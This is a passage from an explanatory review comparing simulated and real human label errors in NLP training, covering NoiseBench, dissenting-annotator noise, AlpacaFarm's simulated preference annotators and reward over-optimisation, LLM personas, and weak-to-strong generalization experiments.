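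The test results support this explanation. Some entities in the test set had also appeared in the training set with a wrong label. At low noise rates, models trained on simulated errors labelled these entities almost as well as entities with correct training labels. Models trained on real errors did badly on the mislabelled entities.

The true gap for the crowd is probably larger than 1.8 points, so the 1.8 and 6.0 points don't show that GPT-3.5's errors were three times as patterned as the crowd's. The simulation matched the real noise word by word, but it produced more wrong entities, probably because a random change to one word can make a whole multi-word name wrong. The noise rate rose by 4.7 points in the crowd simulation and by only 1.6 in the GPT-3.5 one. The simulated crowd errors were still easier to learn from than the real ones, even though there were more of them.

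### Errors that models learn from the start

Many methods for training on noisy labels assume that models learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. If so, stopping training early should keep most of the useful learning and avoid most of the errors.

To check this, Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 passes through the data. After each pass, they scored the model's predictions on its training sentences against both the flawed labels and the reference labels. With simulated errors, the model matched the reference labels better at first and reproduced the flawed ones only later. With real errors, it matched the flawed labels better from the start. Even stopping training at the best possible point raised the average F1 only from 77.2 to 77.8.

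GPT-3.5's errors behaved like the crowd's here, and the same thing happened with expert and GPT-3.5 labels for German news. LLM errors are therefore better than random label flips for testing whether early stopping works.

The researchers call this "immediate memorization", but a model can also learn a wrong label from other examples without memorising it. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, separated the two using the crowd labels for CIFAR-10. They trained 1,500 image classifiers, each without a random part of the data, and estimated for each label

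memorisation = P(model gives this label | image in training) − P(model gives this label | image left out)

Suppose a worker labelled a deer as a horse. A classifier that calls it a horse only after training on that image has memorised the error, while one that calls it a horse without having seen it has learned the mistake from other images. Lim and colleagues found more mistakes of the second kind among the human errors than among simulated class-dependent errors with the same matrix. These mistakes often fell on groups of similar images, such as a cluster of deer that workers had called horses. The classifiers often failed to learn the simulated errors at all.

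### Which methods come out ahead

NoiseBench also compares six methods for learning from noisy labels. The table shows how much each changed F1 relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Crowd, majority vote | GPT-3.5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | +3.6 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Co-regularisation | +1.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Confident learning | −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Meta self-refinement | −2.1 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
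| Learning to reweight | −3.0 | +2.7 | −7.7 |
| CrossWeigh | −5.6 | −1.7 | −0.2 |

BOND, in which a "teacher" model relabels the data for a "student", worked best on the crowd's errors but did worse than ordinary training on GPT-3.5's. Learning to reweight, which gives suspicious examples less influence, showed the reverse pattern, so someone who chose a method by testing it on GPT-3.5's errors would have picked one that did worse than ordinary training on the crowd's labels.

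The rank correlation between the crowd and GPT-3.5 columns is −0.09, so the order of methods in one column is almost useless for predicting the order in the other. The correlation between the crowd and expert columns is also −0.09, so real expert errors were no better than GPT-3.5's for predicting which methods would suit crowd labels. Human errors differ between groups of annotators, and an LLM that imitated experts perfectly could still mislead someone who works with crowd labels.

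These rankings are rough. Each score averages three runs, and some scores varied by about four points between runs, including the top score for GPT-3.5, which came from learning to reweight. The noise rates also differ, from 5.5% for experts to 45.6% for GPT-3.5, and a method that works well with heavy noise may do harm when there is little noise.

The trained models also made different kinds of errors. The one trained on the crowd's majority vote found 72% of the people named in the test set, while the one trained on GPT-3.5's labels found 98%. Both found only about 45% of organisations. The crowd-trained model's "something else" labels were right 84% of the time, compared with 13% for the GPT-3.5-trained model. Missed entities made up 55% of the crowd-trained model's errors and 21% of the GPT-3.5-trained model's.

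### Newer LLMs and a fairer comparison

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and newer models label entities much better. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) relabeled the NoiseBench sentences with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its F1 was between 75.1 and 85.0 depending on the prompt, compared with 55.4 for GPT-3.5 on the same sentences. On legal texts, *IntLawNER* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.861 for GPT-5.5 with five examples in the prompt, slightly above the 0.849 of a version of XLM-RoBERTa.

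The kinds of error changed too. With a basic prompt, 43% of gpt-oss-120b's errors were labels on things that aren't entities, much as with GPT-3.5. With an automatically refined prompt, the largest group was entities given the wrong type, at 50%. With a third, more detailed prompt, no kind of error exceeded 29%. On medical texts, most of the model's errors were missed entities, as the crowd's had been on news. The mix of errors in NoiseBench is therefore specific to one model, prompt and task.

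How LLM labels differ from human ones also depends on the language. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the human annotators' guidelines. Claude did best, with an average F1 of 0.497 against a human annotator's labels, compared with 0.741 between people. In one set of English sentences, people marked 682 entities and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, but in Hebrew and Korean all three models marked 30 to 60% fewer entities than people did.

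Some errors of newer models look human. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that wrong entity types were the most common error of a fine-tuned Llama model, at 38.2%. For example, the model labeled "Permian" a location, although the CoNLL-03 guidelines put adjectives that come from place names under "something else". The crowd made much the same mistake with "Swiss". But people and LLMs can also disagree about that category. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), GPT-5 checked labels on Luxembourgish sentences and agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other (κ of 0.62, against 0.66). Yet among sentences with a "something else" entity, it rejected every one that both human annotators had accepted.

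The more accurate labels also allow a fairer test, because gpt-oss-120b's best set has nearly the same noise rate as the best-case crowd labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues (2026) trained models on both and tried methods that ignore suspicious words during training. One ignores words that the annotator left unmarked but the model being trained labels as entities. Another ignores words that the annotator marked as entities but the model labels differently. These are the results for XLM-RoBERTa, which scored 94.8 with clean labels.

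| Training labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Ignore suspected missed entities | Ignore suspect entity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, best case | 15.6% | 85.1 | 86.8 | 80.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.0% | 84.4 | 83.1 | 86.6 |

The LLM's errors lowered performance by about as much as the crowd's did (10.4 points versus 9.7), but they changed which method worked better. The method that helped with the crowd's errors hurt with the LLM's, and the other method did the opposite. The order also flipped for DistilBERT, a smaller model, so the reversal probably isn't due to chance in one training run.

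The likely reason is that 59% of the crowd's errors were missed entities, compared with 27% of the LLM's. The name lists' errors were also mostly missed entities, and the method that did better with the crowd's errors also did better with these. Tests using errors from an LLM that missed entities as often as people do might therefore rank these two methods correctly. But matching the mix of errors wouldn't be enough for every method. Meta self-refinement raised F1 by 5 points with the name lists' errors and lowered it by 2 with the crowd's, even though the two mixes were similar.

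Treating the best-case labels as human is complicated because their remaining errors are those no worker corrected, and a real project couldn't select these labels without knowing the answers. No LLM version has a noise rate close to that of the ordinary majority vote.

### Using the annotators who disagreed

Researchers can sometimes get human errors from existing datasets, without hiring anyone or asking an LLM. Many datasets have several labels for each item, only one of which becomes final. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) replaced some of the final labels with rejected ones in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*.

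The "dissenting label" method randomly picks items where an annotator disagreed with the final label, and replaces the final label with that annotator's. This imitates poor quality control. The "dissenting worker" method picks one annotator and substitutes all of that person's disagreeing labels, then moves on to another annotator until it reaches the desired noise rate. This imitates an annotator with a gap in their training.

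In the customer message example, one worker in ten might label every complaint phrased as a question as a "question" and be outvoted each time. If the dissenting worker method picks this person, it restores all of those wrong labels. The dissenting label method restores only some of them and mixes them with other people's slips. Random flips would spread the errors over all the messages, including ones that nobody would get wrong.

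With both methods, every wrong label is one that a person gave to that item. This makes the errors realistic, regardless of how much harm they do. A third method, "crowd majority", uses the crowd's vote wherever it differs from an expert label, so it captures mistakes that most workers share.

Chong and colleagues tested the methods on tweets in which annotators had labelled each word's part of speech. They measured how surprising each label was to a trained model, using its loss:

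loss = −log P(label | item)

Random errors are easy to spot because the model gives them a very low probability. The researchers calculated the distance between the losses of wrong labels and those of correct ones. A smaller distance means the errors are harder to spot.

| Source of errors | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-dependent noise | 5.23 | 4.91 |
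| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Errors already in the dataset | – | 2.67 |

Errors from dissenting annotators were harder to spot than random ones, as were the real errors in the film reviews. The comparison between dissenting annotators' errors and real errors is indirect, because neither dataset contains both. The researchers found the real errors by checking labels to which models gave a low probability, so they will have missed the errors to which models gave the highest probability. The true distance for the film reviews is therefore probably below 2.67.

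Human errors in the test labels can also hide the harm done by errors in the training labels. A model trained on crowd-majority labels for the tweets appeared to be 89.3% accurate when the test labels had the same kind of errors, but it was 82.0% accurate against the expert labels. The model had learned some of the crowd's systematic errors, which were scored as correct when the test labels shared them.

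These methods need each annotator's separate labels, which many datasets don't include, and the dissenting worker method also needs a record of who gave each label. A rejected label may be reasonable, so some of the noise these methods add may be human label variation rather than error. Neither dissenting method can restore an error that every annotator made. Still, when the separate labels are available, they are a more direct source of human error than an LLM.

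### Human and LLM noise for hallucination detectors

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) applied both of Chong and colleagues' dissenting methods alongside LLM label noise. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers that three LLMs wrote using a source text. Annotators marked whether the source supported each sentence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any sentence was unsupported. About 35% of the answers were hallucinations. The task was hard, and individual annotators were only about 77% accurate, so the reference labels come from votes among up to six people.

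The benchmark has four sets of flawed training labels. One comes from an LLM judge that tried to label the answers correctly. The other three come from the dissenting worker method, the dissenting label method and random flips, and each has 15% wrong labels. Chen and colleagues say in one place that all four sets have 15% wrong labels, but they also report that the judge was 74.9% accurate, which would mean about 25% of its labels were wrong.

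They tested three detectors that use labelled examples: a small Mistral model fine-tuned on the training set, a larger LLM prompted with three labelled examples, and the same larger LLM with a prompt that an automatic tool had improved. The table shows F1 against the reference labels.

| Training labels | Fine-tuned model | Prompt with examples | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.670 |
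| LLM judge | 0.643 | not tested | not tested |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.687 | 0.656 |

The judge's errors lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 by 0.020, human errors lowered it by 0.025 and 0.031, and random flips lowered it by 0.032. Since random flips did similar harm, we can't use these drops to distinguish realistic errors from unrealistic ones. With 645 test answers, differences this small could be due to chance. If the judge's noise rate really was 25%, its errors also did less harm per wrong label than the human errors.

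TRIVIA+ can't show whether the detectors rank in the same order under LLM errors as under human errors, because only the fine-tuned model was trained on the judge's labels. The order is the same under both kinds of human noise, but it is also the same under random flips and with the reference labels. None of the three detectors is designed to handle noisy labels, and a model prompted with three examples can learn little from bad ones. A useful test would be to train several noise-handling methods on the judge's labels and on human errors at the same noise rate. In Islam and colleagues' experiments with degraded images, the source of the errors changed how such methods behaved, which suggests that the order could well differ.

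The judge's errors differed most clearly from human ones when the researchers put errors in the test labels instead. The prompt with examples, whose true F1 is 0.692, scored 0.682 against the dissenting worker labels and 0.636 against the dissenting label ones, but 0.929 against the judge's. The fine-tuned model's score rose only from a true F1 of 0.663 to 0.708 against the judge's labels. The prompt with examples was an extended version of the judge's own prompt, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes, which were then scored as correct. A researcher who used LLM errors to imitate flawed human test labels would have measured the prompt's lead over the fine-tuned model as 0.22, when the true lead was 0.03.

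## Simulated preference annotators in AlpacaFarm

The entity and hallucination labels had correct answers, at least in principle. Developers also train chatbots on preference labels, for which an annotator reads two responses to the same request and picks the one they prefer. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to simulate these annotators so that researchers could develop training methods without paying for human labels every time. They also ran the same methods on human labels, making this the best-documented attempt to copy human annotators for training research.

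### Reward models and over-optimisation

Preference labels usually train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Dubois and colleagues used the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which R is the score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels.

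The reward model then replaces the annotators. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, trains the chatbot to write higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A reward model is only an estimate of what people like. If it slightly overrates lists, mild optimisation may still improve a chatbot's answers, because lists are often clear, but strong optimisation will produce lists where nobody wants them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for their experiments, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model to represent people's true preferences. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*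 (2026), the gold score rose at first and then fell as the chatbot moved further from its starting point.

### Thirteen annotators and a coin

Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, on 10,000 examples of good responses. The trained model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and both crowd workers and simulated annotators labelled the pairs.

The researchers tested 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed with them most. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, the rate random clicking would produce. Dropping the worker was probably sensible, but using GPT-4 to screen people slightly biases the results toward finding that people and LLMs agree.

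The workers' instructions mentioned helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but the final criterion was the workers' own preference. Much of their disagreement is therefore human label variation. Some choices can still be mistakes, such as when a worker picks a response without noticing a false claim in it.

The simulated pool had 13 annotators, five using GPT-4, four using ChatGPT and four using Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format, number of worked examples and number of pairs presented at once. One GPT-4 annotator was prompted to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. All 13 ran with some randomness in the output.

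To make the training labels noisier, the researchers picked the preferred response at random for about half of the pairs instead of asking an LLM. Half of these random picks will differ from the LLM's choice, so this is equivalent to flipping 25% of the labels at random. It also halved the cost of a thousand labels, from $12 for the pool's labels to $6 for the noisy training labels. A thousand human labels cost $300.

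Without randomly flipped labels, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, almost the same rate as another person (66%). Randomly flipping 25% of the pool's labels would lower its rate to about 57.5% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25).

These rates are low partly because individual choices vary so much. Dubois and colleagues therefore also compared the majority vote of four simulated annotators with that of four people, and the two votes differed on 38% of pairs. Given the 66% figure, two panels of four people would differ on roughly 28 to 34% of pairs, depending on how evenly disagreement is spread. By this estimate, the simulated annotators differed from people somewhat more than one group of people would differ from another.

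### Do the same methods win?

A simulation can be useful without reproducing annotators' individual choices, as long as it ranks training methods correctly. Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated methods once with simulated annotators and once with people. The table shows how often annotators preferred each model's responses to Davinci003's.

| Model | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
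|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 examples) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Expert iteration trains the model on its own best-of-n responses. Binary FeedME trains the model on the responses that annotators preferred, without using a reward model.

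The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94. Adding four models that the researchers evaluated but did not train, including GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, raises it to 0.98. The higher figure makes the agreement look stronger than it is, since almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA. The 0.94 also includes two models that used no preference labels. Only four methods learned from preferences in both settings, and they finished in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

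That is encouraging but limited evidence. PPO also improved on the starting model by similar amounts in simulation (10.1 percentage points) and with people (10.8). Two other methods did badly in simulation, so the researchers didn't evaluate them with people, and we don't know whether they would have done better with human labels.

### Labels that were too consistent

A single GPT-4 prompt gave misleading results about how far to optimise, even though it agreed with people as often as the whole pool did.

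Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on human labels, on the pool's noisy labels and on labels from one GPT-4 prompt. They then optimised chatbots against each reward model, using more PPO steps or a larger n in best-of-n sampling. Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the pool's noisy labels, but kept rising with GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-n with 1,024 responses look much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people. Someone who relied on GPT-4's labels would therefore have chosen the wrong method and optimised for too long.

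In each case, the same kind of annotator supplied the training labels and judged the results. If training on GPT-4's labels gave a chatbot some quirk, GPT-4 would have scored it higher for that quirk in the evaluation, which could have hidden some over-optimisation.

AlpacaFarm tested whether over-optimisation came from the random label flips or from using different annotators. It compared four sets of training labels, using best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses. Two sets came from the single GPT-4 prompt and two from the pool of 13 annotators, and one set in each pair had 25% of its labels flipped at random. Without flips, win rates kept rising for both GPT-4 and the pool, so the flips produced most of the over-optimisation and the different annotators contributed little.

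One reason may be that the pool was less varied than its size suggests. Its annotators fell into three clusters, one for each underlying model, so changing the prompt added less variety than changing the model. Different LLMs also tend to share errors.

A later experiment supports the role of label flips. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared a reward model trained on clean labels with one trained with 30% of the labels randomly flipped. Another reward model, standing in for a human expert, scored the chatbot's responses during PPO. These scores kept improving with clean labels but declined in the later stages with flipped ones.

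The flips also made the resulting chatbot worse. In human evaluation, a chatbot trained with PPO on the noisy pool's labels had a win rate of 43%, slightly below the starting model's 44%. The rate was 50% with the single GPT-4 prompt's labels and 55% with human labels. For training a good chatbot, the single prompt's consistent labels are therefore better than the noisy pool's, even though they imitate human annotators less well.

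### Did the noise match people's?

Dubois and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation with human labels partly to variation between people and within each person's choices. They measured variance as how often one annotation differs from the majority vote of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Variance | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 | No |
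| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

This pattern fits their explanation, but the noisy pool varied more than people did. A rough calculation suggests that flipping 11 to 15% of the pool's labels would have matched people's variance. The lower figure assumes that every pair is equally contentious, and the higher one that some pairs are clear and the rest are toss-ups. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that caused over-optimisation, so the simulation didn't independently predict that effect.

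If flipping 17.5% of labels already made the simulated pool more variable than human annotators, the amount of random variation can't fully explain over-optimisation with human labels. Annotators' habits tied to the content of responses may also have contributed. For example, if one worker always chooses lists, the reward model can learn a preference that most people don't have. This explanation is tentative because the variance estimates are rough and the researchers didn't test it.

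Random flips can't imitate such habits. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B. After a program flips 25% of the labels, 65% still favour A (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Whatever the original split, the flips halve its distance from 50% without changing which response is ahead. With enough labels, a reward model will still learn the same ranking, but it needs about four times as many to learn it with equal confidence.

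Now suppose that 60% of annotators choose a fluent response with a false claim over a plainer, correct one, because they don't check the claim. Collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to score the false response higher. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring fluent but false responses among the common errors in preference data, along with favouring longer responses because they look more helpful. If the people who evaluate the finished chatbot don't check the claims either, its win rate will rise and the problem won't show up as over-optimisation.

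AlpacaFarm thus mainly reproduced the inconsistency of human labels and one consequence of that inconsistency. The most important part of its simulation was randomness that did not depend on the responses.

### Flipped labels in later research

Later researchers often kept the random label flips but left out the simulated annotators' other features. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained its reward models with 25% label noise, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) did the same "to more closely model real-world data distributions". *PORT* (November 2026) still used random flips, at a rate of 30%, to represent noisy annotation.

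The rate of suspicious labels varies too widely across human preference datasets for a single figure to represent them all. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an automatic tool to flag such labels in several datasets, including 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all of which came from people. Flagged labels aren't necessarily wrong, and many may be reasonable minority preferences.

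*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tried a more realistic way of flipping labels. It flipped them more often when a reward model gave the two responses similar scores, on the grounds that people are more likely to mislabel close calls. This imitates people's mistakes on close calls but not a consistent bias, such as favouring the more fluent response.

As with entity labels, how well a training method handles noise can depend on the kind of noise. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated annotators whose errors depended on features of the behaviour they were comparing. These errors were substantially harder to identify and filter out than the uniform noise that existing methods mostly assume. A method that performs well with AlpacaFarm's random label flips may therefore do worse with people's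 actual mistakes.

### A shared taste for length and lists

The simulated annotators shared some of people's stylistic preferences. People chose the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators chose it 64% of the time. People chose responses with lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated annotators.

These are overall rates, so they don't show that people and LLMs favoured length in the same pairs. Preferring a longer response isn't always a mistake either, because the longer response may be more complete. But the preference had similar effects at first. Training on either human or simulated preferences made responses much longer than the starting model's average of 278 characters. The researchers found false claims in the longer responses and couldn't tell whether training had improved accuracy.

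With more PPO steps, the chatbots' average response length fell when they were trained on human labels, from 683 characters after 40 steps to 496 after 200. In simulation, it rose from 637 after 20 steps to 863 after 80. This difference may be partly due to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was ten times weaker in simulation. Even so, win rates can rise and fall in the same way while the chatbots' writing changes differently.

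The simulated annotators also had biases of their own. They favoured whichever response came first and responses written by the model judging them. To limit these effects, Dubois and colleagues randomised the order of the responses and gave all the methods they compared the same training data, but they warned that they may have missed other biases.

### More models, or more personas

AlpacaFarm's LLMs date from 2023 or earlier, and a pool of newer ones might better reproduce the variation among human annotators without randomly flipped labels. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, using natural language inference, the task in *VariErr NLI*. They gave LLMs the exact instructions that people had received and treated each output as a separate participant.

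The researchers created variety by changing randomness settings, using models of different sizes from the same family, and pooling unrelated models. Groups of models could produce distributions of labels similar to people's. But their judgements and patterns of disagreement were still idiosyncratic, so a similar distribution didn't mean that the models disagreed as people do.

The explanations differed more visibly. The models' were longer than people's but varied much less in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that LLMs can help generate diverse annotations but aren't "drop-in replacements" for people, especially when a project needs to represent real differences in judgement.

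Another approach is to give one model several identities. Giorgi and colleagues' simulated hate speech annotators disagreed with each other much less often than real ones did. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with Llama 2 13B. On 1,120 tweets about Brexit, agreement between six people was low (α = 0.35). Agreement between six personas, such as "Male Muslim Migrant", ranged from 0.58 to 0.81, depending on the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt asked the personas about hate "towards Brexit", while the original annotators labelled hate speech more generally.

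Raising the temperature makes personas disagree more, but the extra disagreement seems to be mostly random. Sarumi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each annotator's labels for user-chatbot conversations, some of them abusive. The table shows results for a classifier that was given each annotator's identity.

| Source of labels | Agreement (α) | F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.65 | 88.5 |
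| Personas, temperature 0.1 | 0.87 | 84.4 |
| Personas, temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 69.9 |
| Personas, temperature 0.8 | 0.60 | 63.5 |

At the two higher temperatures, the personas disagreed about as much as people did, but their labels were far harder to predict, even though the classifier had more examples per persona than per person. F1 depends on how common each label is, which could explain part of the gap, but a difference of almost 20 points or more suggests that people's disagreements followed patterns that the personas' did not.

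The Brexit tweets show the same pattern. Giving a classifier the identity of the person who labelled each tweet raised its F1 from 68.6 to 77.6, while giving it the identity of the persona lowered F1 slightly, from 72.2 to 69.4. The people apparently had consistent individual habits that the classifier could learn, and the personas mostly didn't.

Individual personas also did not correspond well to individual people. In the chatbot conversations, seven of the eight human annotators most resembled "Olivia", a white British woman, and the eighth most resembled "Sophia". The other six personas were nobody's closest match. One of them, "Emma", had the same description as Olivia apart from the name, so the closest match may have little to do with the identity in the prompt. These results also come from a single old model, and newer ones might follow a persona better.

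Training an LLM on a person's past labels seems more promising than describing the person to it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that prompting an LLM to imitate a particular annotator gave limited and unstable results, while training it on that annotator's own labels and explanations captured their behaviour better. Such training could extend an existing set of human labels, but researchers would first have to collect enough labels from each person.

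## Weak models in place of fallible human supervisors

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators stood in for people who could mostly judge the answers they read. Some researchers instead use models to imitate the mistakes people make when they supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. Real examples of these mistakes are hard to study because researchers need to know the right answers, which are least available on tasks that people can't judge.

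In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an analogy in which a small model represents the human supervisor and a larger model represents the more capable system.

### A small model teaches a larger one

Burns and colleagues first trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

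share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 63.7%. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. A more capable student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels but recovered only 42% of its gap, because it reached 74.9% with correct labels.

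The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family to classify text in 22 tasks, solve chess puzzles and predict which chatbot responses people prefer. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on the text tasks, but students usually recovered only about 10% of it when predicting preferences.

Burns and colleagues also added a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

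### Are human errors easier to copy?

A student can fail by learning to predict its supervisor's labels instead of the correct ones. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which suggests that they did this to some extent. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

Burns and colleagues worry that this encouraging trend won't hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a very capable model may be good at predicting human mistakes, but it gets no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. If human errors are easier to copy, experiments with weak models make human supervision look more effective than it is.

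They tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to each question that gave the weak model's label as someone's opinion, so the student could copy it without learning anything about the supervisor. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence term. The test shows how much damage copying can do but doesn't measure how easily a model would copy people.

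However, a single model's errors may be more consistent than a crowd's, as with the LLM labels in BeGIN, and therefore easier to copy. Which errors are easier to copy depends on how much of the human error is systematic, and Burns and colleagues could not measure that because they had no human supervisors.

### The same accuracy with different errors

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used simple classifiers as both supervisor and student, and had them answer science questions using features from a language model. The supervisor saw only some of the features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

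They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that saw 300 features. The student became about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, but no better, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

For three text datasets, they then made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. Depending on the set, they put the errors on random items, the longest texts, the shortest texts, the items a strong model was least confident about, or the items it got right with the most confidence. The share of the gap recovered varied widely across these sets. Students often learned the task before they began copying the real weak model's errors, but they copied errors on the longest texts much sooner. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

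None of these patterns came from people. Errors on long texts might resemble those of an annotator who skims, but that is a guess. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it's easy to choose errors that produce good results, such as random ones, and that researchers need to study the structure of human errors.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain the differences mathematically for a simple kind of student, which keeps the patterns it can represent and discards the rest:

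student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

In one of their examples, the supervisors in two cases have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. This would happen if, for instance, the student had an error of 2 with perfect labels and picked up 1 unit of the supervisor's error in the first case and 4 in the second. A person and a weak model with equal accuracy could therefore train students of very different quality.

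Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which case applies, so someone needs to supply some correct labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its theoretical framework, a model trained on biased weak labels does not converge on the right answers, even as the number of labels grows.

### Small models and hurried people

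Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy by having third-graders supervise a strong model. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) came closer to such a check in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, which used both small models and people working under time limits as unreliable supervisors.

Ye and colleagues studied two stages of chatbot training. In the first, a model learns from example answers. In the second, it usually learns from comparisons between its own answers. For this second stage, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They made both the examples and the comparisons unreliable.

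They proposed iterative label refinement (ILR) as an alternative to the second stage. ILR uses comparisons to repair the example answers:

1. Split the examples in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace a limited number of the answers that lose.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples, then repeat.

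Most of the evidence comes from small models. People supervised only one of the tasks.

| | Small models as supervisors | People as supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Maths, database queries, safe instruction-following | General instruction-following |
| Supervisors | Models with 2 or 7 billion parameters | Online workers with 1–2 minutes per answer and up to a minute per comparison |
| Students | 7 or 70 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
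| DPO | Little or no improvement, sometimes a decline | Slow improvement, or quick improvement that levelled off |
| ILR | Improved in all four settings | Improved more than DPO |

ILR beat DPO with both small-model and human supervisors, so the choice of supervisor did not change the answer to the researchers' main question. Under the three-part test for substitute noise, this counts as a match in the order of the methods. But with only two methods, the order would match by chance half the time.

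Their other main conclusion, that DPO fails when supervision is unreliable, did not hold with people. DPO improved the model at first, and Ye and colleagues say the human results most resembled their experiments with unreliable examples but reliable comparisons. They suggest that people can compare answers to ordinary instructions fairly well even in a hurry. Someone who had used only small models as supervisors would have concluded that DPO was nearly useless here.

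It's hard to say whether the supervisor caused this difference. The closest small-model experiment used mostly the same kind of instructions, but its student had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and its data included safety questions. To isolate the supervisor's effect, Ye and colleagues would need to train the same student on small-model labels for the 1,000 instructions that people answered.

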